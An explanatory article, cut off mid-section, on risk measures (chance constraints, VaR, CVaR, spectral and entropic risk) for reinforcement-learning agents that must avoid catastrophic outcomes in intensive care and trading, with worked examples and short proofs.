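# Risk-sensitive multi-agent policies for avoiding catastrophic events in healthcare and finance

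## Learning agents, catastrophic events and why their probability matters

A risk-sensitive policy is a decision rule that a computer learns using an objective with extra weight on rare, very bad outcomes. Researchers have proposed such policies for healthcare and finance, where software that adjusts a patient's drugs or trades a portfolio can do well almost every time and still cause a death or a bankruptcy. The problem is multi-agent when several such programs act on the same patient, hospital or market. Its mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the study of financial risk and game theory.

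### Policies, episodes and games

In intensive care, someone reads a patient's blood pressure and laboratory values every few hours and sets the dose of a drug. In reinforcement learning, the person or program that sets the dose is the agent, the patient's condition is the state, and the dose is the action. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. It may be random, with a probability for each possible dose. One stay, from admission to discharge or death, is an episode.

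A trading book, the set of positions that one desk of a bank or fund holds, fits the same scheme. The state is the market prices and current holdings, an action is an order to buy or sell, and an episode might be the life of one hedge or a year of trading.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything in the history that still matters, such as the total dose a patient has received.

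In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a good policy from experience by acting, receiving rewards and adjusting the policy. The usual goal is to maximize the expected total reward, which is an average over all the episodes the policy could produce. A constrained MDP also limits the expected totals of other quantities, such as hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. Each agent picks an action, the next state depends on all the actions together, and each agent may have its own rewards and costs. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) describes a medical version, with separate learning agents for the brain, heart and kidneys of one patient. A diuretic that the kidney agent recommends can change the blood pressure that the heart agent manages. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes trading in the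 same way, with traders who observe a shared market, act at the same moment and collect rewards as the market changes.

Even without considering risk, learning is harder when other agents are also learning, because the same action in the same state can have different results over time. The convergence guarantees of single-agent reinforcement learning assume that the environment does not change in this way. Estimates of how often failures occur can also become outdated as the other agents change their policies.

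### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic event is a severe outcome that is hard or impossible to reverse and that the designers name in advance. It need not affect society as a whole. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) applies the word to any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

Someone has to specify which outcomes are catastrophic, because an MDP does not distinguish unacceptable outcomes from merely bad ones. The choice can be arbitrary. Agents that learn Atari games may die millions of times in training without this being a concern, so *Trial without Error* (2017) chose some events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the chosen catastrophe was letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game.

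Hospitals have a more carefully considered list of catastrophic events. The Joint Commission accredits many American healthcare organisations, and its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) covers events that reach a patient and result in death, severe harm or permanent harm. Some entries include a threshold that a program could check, such as a radiotherapy dose more than 25% above the planned dose. The policy also counts surgery at the wrong site, whatever the outcome.

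The list cannot be applied directly to a learning agent. It is broader than the definition above, which requires an outcome to be both severe and hard to reverse, because it includes severe harm of any duration and permanent harm of any severity. It also excludes harm caused mainly by the natural course of the illness, and a record that a patient died does not show whether the illness was the main cause. The list also gives no probabilities. American facilities reported 1,575 such events for 2024, 21% of them associated with a death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024*, but reporting is voluntary and the Joint Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency.

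Catastrophes take three mathematical forms, which differ in what an agent has to keep track of.

An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. Death is a clear example, and modellers often treat insolvency the same way. If entering the failure state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the expected total cost equals the probability of ever failing. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, a rule such as "probability of death at most δ" then becomes an ordinary constraint on an MDP. The equality holds exactly only without discounting, because a discount factor below one gives later failures less weight. Insolvency is absorbing only if the model defines it that way. In *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (2013), a bank defaults if the logarithm of its reserves reaches a set negative level before a set date, but it continues borrowing and lending until that date.

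**A cumulative loss above a threshold** builds up over an episode without any single disastrous step. For example, eight losing days of 3% each take a fund past a 20% loss limit. Radiation dose adds up similarly. The agent needs a running total because the latest price or laboratory value may look harmless on its own.

**A system-wide event** arises from many agents at once and does not show up in any single agent's record. The International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies defined the financial kind for the G20 (Central Banking, *Multilaterals define systemic importance*). According to IADI's *Systemic Risk*, the definition covers any breakdown in financial services that results from damage to some or all of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. The number of agents can matter as much as what each one does. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents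 or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 AI trading agents on staggered cycles caused a crash in 13% of runs, and 600 caused one in 97%. Developers still test AI systems mostly in isolation (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025), even though errors that are acceptable in one system can compound across a network.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, even though one episode in ten costs four times the budget. If each episode is one patient's treatment and the cost is the number of hours of dangerously low blood pressure, ten patients each spend 100 hours in that state.

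The example comes from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). A second policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same mean cost. A common training method adjusts the penalty on cost based on the gap between the mean cost and the budget, so it makes the same adjustment for both policies.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured the size of the problem by running five standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated robot-navigation tasks with a mean-cost budget of 25. They evaluated each trained policy over 100 episodes. The average cost over the worst tenth of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these results are weaker evidence of the problem than they look, because the policies exceeded the budget on mean cost too. Only one of the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task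 met it, with a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. Even that policy achieved very little, scoring 2.9 on a task where three of the other algorithms scored about 25. The results also come from simulated robots, and costs on a ward or a trading desk could have quite different distributions.

Averages are even more misleading when a loss cannot be undone. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a delivery robot in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone will destroy the robot. A safe detour takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the detour 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing more.

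The agent chooses wrongly partly because it averages over a single trip. With these numbers, the detour has the higher expected running total from the 23rd trip onwards, so an agent that maximised the expected total over a long enough horizon would take the detour.

In their other example, which is harder to dismiss, a player starts with 100 and bets repeatedly on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four results are losses. One win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. Over more rounds, the typical player's wealth drifts towards zero, and the mean keeps rising only because of the gains of a shrinking minority. Baumann and colleagues report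 that a widely used learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also settled on a losing policy in this game.

Such a process is non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many runs differs from the average over time within one run. A trading book that reinvests its gains resembles the coin game. A hospital differs because it treats many patients, so an average over them describes its actual results, although each patient gets only one run.

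Irreversible loss also undermines the way these agents usually learn. Plaut and colleagues observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour and keep what works. The proofs behind those guarantees assume either that mistakes do no lasting damage or that the world resets with each episode. A patient or an insolvent firm cannot be reset the way a simulator can.

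### Small chances over many steps

If a trading desk has a 0.1% chance of ruin each day, independently of other days, its chance of surviving a year of 250 trading days is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. Its chance of ruin is therefore about 22% within one year and about 71% within five. To hold the yearly chance to 1%, the desk would need a daily chance of roughly one in 25,000.

Assuming independence simplifies this calculation but is not necessary. Plaut and colleagues define each step's chance of avoiding catastrophe as conditional on no catastrophe so far, so the product of those chances is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe even if the steps are dependent. The formula does require each day's conditional chance of catastrophe, which may rise sharply after a run of losses has used up the firm's capital.

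Because risk compounds, a learning agent isn't safe just because its average risk per decision approaches zero. Suppose an agent that faces T decisions gets its risk per decision down to 1/√T. The risk is 1% each for 10,000 decisions and 0.1% each for a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe approaches certainty as T grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total probability of catastrophe, beyond what a human mentor's own policy would incur, to go to zero. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that rarely consults the mentor is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. Their proof that an agent can meet the requirement assumes that the mentor's policy is of a learnable type and that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations.

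*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) states that one can observe only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how probable it was. A trading desk with a 0.1% daily chance of ruin has about a 78% chance of surviving a given year, and if it does, its record of catastrophes is the same as that of a desk with no risk at all.

### Separate patients and connected firms

Healthcare and finance have different reasons to care about these probabilities. If 250 patients each have an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal treatment error, the expected number of deaths is 0.25, and the chance of two or more is under 3%. If 250 banks each have a 0.1% chance of failure but are linked so tightly that either all fail or none do, the expected number of failures is also 0.25, but there is a 0.1% chance of losing every bank at once.

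For the hospital, good outcomes for other patients do not offset a death. A market regulator also has to ask how many firms would fail together. Debts link firms, and ACT Wiki's *Systemic risk* describes how one participant's failure to pay can leave others unable to meet their own obligations. Prices also link them, since a forced sale by one fund lowers the value of the same asset for everyone else who holds it.

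Caution by individual agents sometimes makes the whole system safer. In the interbank model of *Risk-Sensitive Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2024), individual and systemic defaults both become less likely as the banks become more risk-averse. But the banks in this model are all equally risk-averse, so the result may not hold in a market where firms differ.

The contrast between the sectors is limited because patients compete for the same beds and staff, so a surge can harm many of them together. If every ward also runs the same software policy, one mistaken rule affects every patient it applies to, and the independence assumed in the calculation above no longer holds. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as one of the main risks of multi-agent AI.

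### How little work joins the pieces

Very few publications study multiple learning agents in healthcare or finance with an explicit probability of catastrophe. The closest in finance is probably *Dynamic Reinsurance Treaty Bidding via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dong and Finlay, 2025). It models reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers, as learning agents that bid for contracts without seeing one another's bids. Each agent's reward subtracts a multiple of its CVaR. In simulation, the agents achieved up to 20% lower tail risk than conventional pricing rules, but their objective penalises large losses without limiting the probability of insolvency. The interbank model does produce default probabilities, but it is theoretical, and the banks' behaviour follows from equations the modellers wrote.

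In healthcare, the multi-organ study uses several learning agents and real mortality data. It evaluates the agents by checking whether mortality was lower where clinicians' doses had been close to the agents' recommendations, which does not bound any patient's probability of death. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the direct use of multi-agent control in safety-critical healthcare networks as "largely unaddressed".

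Kushwaha and colleagues call safe multi-agent learning a young research area. Most of the work concerns teams that share a goal, and the researchers list competing agents, such as trading companies that each need to avoid bankruptcy, among the open problems. Most usable evidence therefore comes from single agents or from simulated markets and patients.

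## Objectives that penalise rare large losses

Before an agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe, its designers have to write that aim as a formula. Several formulas are common, and they can rank the same policies differently. Let L be the total loss over one episode, measured in a unit such as money or hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Let d be the threshold above which the designers count a loss as catastrophic.

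Three imaginary policies make the differences visible, with d set at 100:

- Policy A loses 120 with probability 4%, and otherwise nothing.
- Policy B loses 1,000 with probability 1%, and otherwise nothing.
- Policy C loses 110 with probability 3%, and otherwise 10.

### The main formulas

The expected-cost constraint of a constrained MDP requires the average loss over episodes, E[L], to be at most a budget c. Policy A has the lowest mean loss, 4.8, against 10 for B and 13 for C. A policy with a low mean loss can still have rare large losses. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that the constraint can also permit a violation in every episode. If the budget is two hours of dangerously low blood pressure, a policy that puts every patient through two such hours satisfies the constraint.

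If losses are never negative, the mean still limits the probability of a large loss. Each episode with a loss above d adds more than d to the total, so P(L > d) ≤ E[L]/d (Markov's inequality). This bound is often loose. For it to guarantee at most a 1% chance of a loss above d, the mean loss would have to be 1 or less, yet policy B has a chance of exactly 1% with a mean of 10.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the loss L exceeds a threshold d (P(L > d) ≤ δ). Policy B does best, with a probability of 1%, against 3% for C and 4% for A. The constraint doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds d, or for differences between losses below d. For sequential decisions, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at least once during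 an episode. A separate limit at each step would be much weaker, because small risks accumulate over the episode.

Value at risk (VaR) turns the chance constraint around by fixing the probability and reporting a loss:

VaR(α) = the smallest v for which P(L ≤ v) ≥ 1 − α

Requiring VaR(α) ≤ d is the same as requiring P(L > d) ≤ α. At the 5% level, VaR is 0 for A and B and 10 for C. These values exclude all three catastrophes, because each has a probability below 5%. In *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori describe portfolios that almost always earn a little and occasionally lose a great deal, as an insurance seller does. If the insured event has a probability below 5%, the portfolio's 5% VaR is negative, which looks like a guaranteed profit.

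CVaR, also called expected shortfall, averages the losses in the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from 0 to α

Policy A's worst 5% of episodes consists of the 4% that lose 120 and another 1% that lose nothing, so its CVaR at 5% is (4% × 120 + 1% × 0)/5% = 96. The same calculation gives 200 for B and 70 for C.

When losses are discrete, as they are here, averaging all losses at least as large as VaR can give the wrong tail average. For policy A, VaR is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so this gives the plain mean, 4.8. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the various definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ for others. They also prove that the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes equals the minimum over v of v + E[max(L − v, 0)]/α. Optimisation methods tend to use this second form because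 it does not require sorting the outcomes.

CVaR does not depend on anything outside the worst fraction. If two treatment policies have the same worst 5% of outcomes and one of them cures far more of the remaining patients, their CVaR at 5% is equal. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures for Online and Offline*, refer to this as "blindness to success" and use spectral risk measures instead:

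spectral risk = ∫ VaR(u) φ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) are never negative, integrate to 1 and never rise as u moves from the worst outcomes to the best. Equal weights give the mean, and weights of 1/α up to level α and zero afterwards give CVaR. A mixture of the two covers both the tail and the ordinary cases, but the designer has to justify the whole weight curve. For example, policy C ranks first when the mean and CVaR at 5% each have half the weight, but policy A ranks first once the mean has more than about 76%.

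Entropic risk weights losses exponentially:

entropic risk = (1/β) × ln E[exp(βL)], with β > 0

The entropic risk measure is close to the mean loss when β is near zero and approaches the largest possible loss as β grows. Policy A has the lowest value with β = 0.01, and policy C does with β = 0.1. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian note in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) that classical risk-sensitive control concentrated on this measure, which also avoids the time inconsistency of CVaR in sequential problems. Its drawback is that β does not correspond to a probability or threshold that a doctor or regulator would recognise. The expectation used to calculate it can also be infinite when losses are heavy-tailed, which is common in markets.

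A worst-case objective minimises the largest possible loss, however unlikely that loss is. It favours policy C, whose loss never exceeds 110. It is nearly useless in intensive care, where a patient may die under any policy, so all policies tie. Wachi and colleagues discuss related constraints that must hold with probability one, and warn that these stricter limits usually mean lower reward.

| Measure | A | B | C | Preferred |
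| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean loss | 4.8 | 10 | 13 | A |
| Probability of a loss above 100 | 4% | 1% | 3% | B |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0 | 10 | A or B |
| CVaR at 5% | 96 | 200 | 70 | C |
| Spectral (half mean, half CVaR at 5%) | 50.4 | 105 | 41.5 | C |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | 8.9 | 540 | 15.0 | A |
| Worst case | 120 | 1,000 | 110 | C |

### Two bounds on the probability of catastrophe

Many learning algorithms control CVaR or expected cost, whereas a hospital or regulator may want to limit the probability of catastrophe. Two short proofs connect these measures to that probability.

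If CVaR(α) ≤ d, then P(L > d) ≤ α:

1. VaR(u) cannot fall as u gets smaller. CVaR(α) averages VaR(u) over levels no greater than α, so it is at least VaR(α).
2. If CVaR(α) is at most d, VaR(α) is therefore at most d as well.
3. By the definition of VaR, the loss stays at or below VaR(α) with probability at least 1 − α. It stays at or below d with at least that probability, so it exceeds d with probability at most α.

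A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still violate the matching CVaR limit, so the CVaR limit is stricter. Policy B, for example, has a 1% probability of a loss above 100, which is within the 5% allowed, but its CVaR at 5% is 200.

A CVaR limit equal to the catastrophe threshold d can still give a weak guarantee, because it only ensures that the probability of a loss above d is at most α. Policy A satisfies "CVaR at 5% no greater than 100" and has a catastrophe in one episode out of 25. To guarantee a probability of at most 0.1%, the designer can lower α to 0.1%, but this leaves very few episodes to average. If losses are never negative, the designer can instead keep α and tighten the limit. When CVaR(α) ≤ d, all episodes with losses above d lie within the worst fraction α, and each contributes more than d to that fraction's total loss, so P(L > d) ≤ α × CVaR(α)/d. For a threshold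 of 100, limiting CVaR at 5% to 2 would therefore guarantee a probability of at most 0.1%.

The other bound concerns unsafe states. Let N be the number of steps that the agent spends in them during an episode. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most E[N]:

1. In an episode without an unsafe step, N is 0. In any other episode, N is at least 1.
2. Score each episode 1 if the agent ever enters an unsafe state and 0 if not. The score never exceeds N.
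3. The average score, which is the probability of ever being unsafe, therefore cannot exceed the average of N.

The proof does not require the steps to be independent. E[N] is also the sum of the per-step probabilities of being unsafe, so this is the union bound (Boole's inequality). Wachi and colleagues use this bound to show that an ordinary expected-cost constraint can replace a joint chance constraint.

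The bound becomes loose when unsafe steps cluster. Suppose 2% of patients develop dangerously low blood pressure, each for ten hourly readings. The expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is then 0.2, so the bound is 20% although the true probability is 2%. Counting only each patient's first unsafe step removes the gap, provided there is no discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure at step 250 would add only about 0.08 to the total instead of 1.

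Chen and colleagues also bound the reward lost through this substitution. Requiring E[N] ≤ δ keeps the agent safe for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, but it excludes some policies that are equally safe by that measure. Over T + 1 steps, the lost reward is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint on the expected share of safe steps, roughly the reward gained per unit of relaxing that constraint. The result assumes that the agent's model can represent any policy. The bound suggests that little reward is lost when δ is small, although λ may be large where safety is hard to achieve.

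### The case against minimising probability alone

Minimising only the probability of catastrophe ignores the size of the loss. In the example, it leads to policy B, which is the least likely to lose more than 100 but loses 1,000 when it does. Acerbi and colleagues compare two portfolios of 1,000 euros, each with a 5% VaR of 100 euros. One cannot lose more than 100 euros, while the other includes bets on falling prices with no upper limit on the loss. A chance constraint that limits the probability of losing more than 100 euros to 5% accepts both.

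A second objection is that the objective can reward gambling. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that a gambler who must reach a fixed sum by betting at unfavourable odds has the best chance with "bold play", which means staking everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* gives formulas for the size of the effect. Suppose the gambler has 50, needs 100 and bets on red at American roulette, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. Staking all 50 at once succeeds with probability 18/38, or 47%. Staking 1 at a time until reaching 100 or going broke succeeds with probability of about 0.5%, because the house edge applies over many more spins.

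A trading agent that minimises only the probability of ending the year below a threshold has the same incentive. Once it has fallen below the threshold, further losses don't worsen its objective, and a large bet at poor odds may be its best chance of getting back above it.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) describes a related pattern in a model of an investor with a VaR limit, who maximises expected utility but must finish above a wealth floor with probability at least 1 − α. The best plan divides the possible market outcomes into three groups. In good markets, the investor behaves much like one without the limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor buys no protection because insuring against those outcomes costs the most.

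An investor under a VaR limit funds the protection partly by leaving less money for the uninsured outcomes, so large losses are larger than they would have been without the limit. Basak and Shapiro prove that, under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, the expected size of extreme losses also rises. As the market falls, the investor first sells shares, then buys them back and, near the boundary of the uninsured region, holds more than an unconstrained investor would. In the model, volatility in falling markets is higher when many investors follow such limits.

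These results assume continuous trading in a market where investors can insure against every outcome. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* examines the same problem when prices can also jump. It finds that jumps lead the investor towards insuring the portfolio fully, which eases the problem of larger losses, and that an investor who underestimates the jumps fails to meet the VaR limit.

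Basak and Shapiro's own remedy is to limit the expected shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices, so that both the probability and the size of losses count. An investor under this limit loses less in the worst markets, and never holds more shares, than an unconstrained investor. A simplified version of this measure for the three policies is the average amount by which the loss exceeds 100, counting smaller losses as zero. This average is 0.8 for A, 9 for B and 0.3 for C, so policy B drops from first place to last.

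A good reply to the severity objection is that some catastrophes hardly vary in severity. Shepp (2009) retells the Dubins and Savage problem with a gambler who must repay a debt or be killed by the mafia. Falling short by 1 is as bad as falling short by 50, so bold play is sensible. More generally, if the catastrophe causes a loss of K with probability p, no greater than α, and no other outcome causes a loss, the mean loss is pK and CVaR is pK/α. Both rank policies by p alone, so the choice between the measures doesn't matter.

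The reply works better for death than for insolvency. A high-risk operation may be right for a patient who will almost certainly die without it, and the patient bears the result. An insolvent firm's owners may also have nothing more to lose, but its creditors do, and a firm that fails owing 1,000 more than it owns harms them much more than one that fails owing 1 more. Minimising the probability of a loss seems right when the loss is all or nothing for everyone affected. When other people bear the excess loss, the objective needs a term for its size. Even for death, the objective needs separate terms for pain, disability and how soon death comes, because probability alone leaves them out.

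### Coherence and pooling

Banks combine the risks of many desks, and the combined figure ought to make sense. Mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it has four properties, which Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write for costs:

- If one policy's loss is at least as large as another's in every case, so is its risk.
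- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

The last property, subadditivity, means that diversification does not create risk. Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall has all four properties for any distribution with a finite expected loss. VaR can violate subadditivity.

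Policy A alone, for example, has a VaR of 0 at 5%. If a firm runs two independent copies, the chance that at least one loses 120 is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, so the VaR of the pair rises to 120. CVaR at 5% is 96 for each copy and about 124 for the pair, well below the 192 obtained by adding the two separate CVaRs.

Acerbi and colleagues give an example with two bonds that never default together. Each pays 70 with probability 3%, 90 with probability 2% and 100 otherwise, so its expected value is 98.9. They measure losses from that value and obtain a 5% VaR of 8.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. (The chance of default is exactly 5%, and they resolve the tie by taking the larger candidate. The definition above would give −1.1 for each bond, which makes the violation worse.) Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair. An optimiser that minimised VaR would put all the money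 in one bond. Firms that add up the VaR of separate desks, which Acerbi and colleagues say is common, can also underestimate the total. The same problem arises when dividing a risk budget among agents.

Entropic risk is not coherent either. With β = 0.01, doubling every loss under policy A nearly quadruples its entropic risk, from 8.9 to 33.7. This may not be a defect, since doubling a position can more than double the danger to a firm with fixed capital. Subadditivity also matters less in medicine when a single patient bears the loss, because there are no losses to pool.

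Coherence is also useful to people who doubt their models because, as Han and colleagues note, a coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of alternative probability models. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every model that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 20. The worst of these models for policy A raises the chance of losing 120 from 4% to 80%, and 80% × 120 is 96, the CVaR found earlier. CVaR at 5% is therefore an upper limit on the mean loss if the designers have underestimated the chance of a bad episode by a factor of up to 20.

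### Smoothed quantiles

VaR can be a problem in learning because a small change in probability can make it jump. If policy A's chance of losing 120 rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, its VaR at 5% would go from 0 to 120. An agent that estimates probabilities from limited data cannot reliably tell 4.9% from 5.1%, so its objective may change abruptly with each new batch of episodes.

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues smooth the objective by averaging VaR over a short range of slightly worse outcomes. (They write it for rewards, where it averages quantiles just below the target.) With a target of 5% and a buffer of one percentage point, the objective averages VaR(u) for u between 4% and 5%. As the chance of losing 120 rises from 4% to 5%, this average rises steadily from 0 to 120. The measure equals CVaR when the buffer is as wide as the target level, and approaches VaR as the buffer shrinks to zero. They suggest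 starting at the CVaR end and narrowing the buffer as data accumulate.

They prove that, with that schedule, the total shortfall against the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, after an initial period whose length depends on the problem. They also prove that learning is unavoidably harder when a policy's cumulative probability is close to the target level. Even for a fixed policy in a model with two states and one action, calculating the quantile exactly is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

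Smoothing makes the objective more stable, but it does little to prevent catastrophes rarer than the chosen range. With the 5% target and one-point buffer, the smoothed values are 0 for policy A, 0 for B and 10 for C, the same as their VaR. An agent trained on this objective would not be penalised for B's loss of 1,000. The objective would include that loss only if the buffer reached into the worst 1% of outcomes.

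### Who chooses the threshold and the level

Users of these formulas must choose the threshold or level themselves, and small changes can alter the result. If the threshold in the example moves from 100 to 115, policy C has no catastrophes and replaces B as the policy with the lowest probability of one. Policy C is best under CVaR at 5%, but policy A is best at any level above 18%.

In a simulated sale in Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues' study, the choice of quantile level changed how long the seller held out. The seller sees one offer at a time, from 0 to 24, and has ten chances to accept. When it maximised the 10% quantile of its reward, a cautious objective, it accepted any first offer of 14 or more. At the median it waited for at least 22, and at the 90% quantile it accepted only 24. These results are from the best of three training runs at each level, using an approximate version of the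 algorithm, but the direction is what one would expect.

Wachi and colleagues say that the choice of formulation should depend on the level of safety the problem requires. That leaves open who sets the level. In finance, regulators set some levels through capital rules, while a fund's managers may set a stricter loss limit. In a hospital, clinicians can judge which blood pressure is dangerous, but a patient has a strong claim to decide how much risk of death to accept for a chance of a better recovery. One fixed level for every patient would override differences in the risk they are willing to accept.

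The choice also determines whose losses count. Han and colleagues describe a policymaker who wants to protect the poorest 5% of earners by raising their average income, which is a CVaR objective at 5%. The policymaker does not know the true income distribution and must set a second level to decide how much to allow for being wrong about it. In their example this level is 50%, so the policymaker uses the average result over the less favourable half of the plausible distributions.

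## Optimising a tail objective over a sequence of decisions

CVaR and the other risk measures score a complete policy, but an agent searching for a good policy has too many candidates to score each one. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this by calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that can come next. The same method gives the exact probability of a catastrophe that ends the episode, and it can handle a limit on cumulative loss if the state includes a running total of losses. CVaR requires a further change to the method, and both common changes have drawbacks.

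### A catastrophe that ends the episode

Let V(s) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the catastrophe from state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard backward equation of an MDP:

- V(s) = 1 if s is the catastrophe
- V(s) = 0 if s is a safe end, from which no path leads to the catastrophe
- V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) in every other state

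Take a patient who is ill, recovered or dead. A strong drug cures 95% of patients in a day and kills 5%. A gentle drug cures 50%, kills 2% and leaves 48% ill, and they face the same choice the next day. The equation for the ill state is

V(ill) = min(0.05, 0.02 + 0.48 × V(ill))

An algorithm can start with V(ill) = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The values are 0.02, then 0.0296, then 0.0342, and they converge to 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. The gentle drug is therefore the safer choice, even though some patients face its 2% risk several times.

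The starting value matters if the process can loop. Suppose the doctor may also wait, which in this model always leaves the patient ill. The equation then has V(ill) as a third option inside the minimum, and every number from 0 to 3.8% solves it. The true minimum is 0, because the patient never dies if the doctor waits forever. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) identifies the correct value as the least solution, which the algorithm finds if it starts from 0. If it starts from 1, it stops at 3.8%. The objective favours waiting forever because it gives no credit for recovery. Counting "still ill on day 30" as a failure would fix this.

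*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check such an answer without trusting the program that produced it. If applying the right-hand side to a set of proposed values raises none of them, each is an upper bound on the true minimum. Proposing 4% for the ill state gives 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.04 = 3.92%, so the minimum is at most 4%. This bound may not hold for real patients if the model's transition probabilities are wrong.

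The equation also extends to a game in which one player tries to reach the target and another tries to prevent it. It then takes a maximum in one player's states and a minimum in the other's. The players in this game take turns, whereas traders in a market act at the same time.

### Plans that change halfway

When the limit is on cumulative loss, the state can include the running total. Crossing the limit then leads to an absorbing state, so the equation above still applies, although the state space is larger.

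For CVaR, whether an episode belongs to the worst tenth depends on how bad the other possible episodes are, so it cannot be determined from the history of the current episode alone.

Suppose the first step leads with probability 10% to a bad state, where the loss is 100, and otherwise to a good state. In the good state, the agent chooses between action X, which loses 50 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, and action Y, which always loses 10. At the start, the worst 10% of episodes are the ones that reach the bad state, so CVaR at 10% is 100 for either plan. The mean loss is 14.5 with X and 19 with Y, so an agent that breaks ties by the mean plans to choose X. When the agent reaches the good state and recalculates, CVaR at 10% is 50 for X and 10 for Y, so it chooses Y instead.

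This is called time inconsistency, because the agent abandons its plan although nothing unexpected has happened. The ranking of X and Y can also reverse without a tie. With half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR, X scores 57.25 and Y scores 59.5 at the start, but in the good state X scores 27.5 and Y scores 10.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which the agent maximises only the average of its worst 10% of outcomes. With probability 90%, the agent gains 2. Otherwise it reaches a state where it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that loses 2 with probability 10% and gains 1 otherwise. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are the visits to that state, and the gamble's average there is 0.7, so the agent plans to gamble. On arrival, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are a loss of 2, so the agent takes the 0 instead.

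Either choice can be reasonable, depending on which group of patients is used to define the worst tenth. Suppose a hospital writes a policy for 1,000 patients who face X and Y. About 100 of them will each lose 100 whichever option it chooses. For the other 900, X causes a total loss of about 4,500 and Y causes 9,000, so the hospital has a reason to prefer X. A patient who has reached the good state can no longer be one of the 100, and has a reason to prefer Y.

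### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

One repair keeps the original objective, the CVaR of the whole episode's loss (static CVaR), and holds the agent to the plan it made at the start. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott built an algorithm on the formula that writes CVaR as a minimum over v:

1. Choose a loss budget v for the episode.
2. Add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at v, and each loss reduces it.
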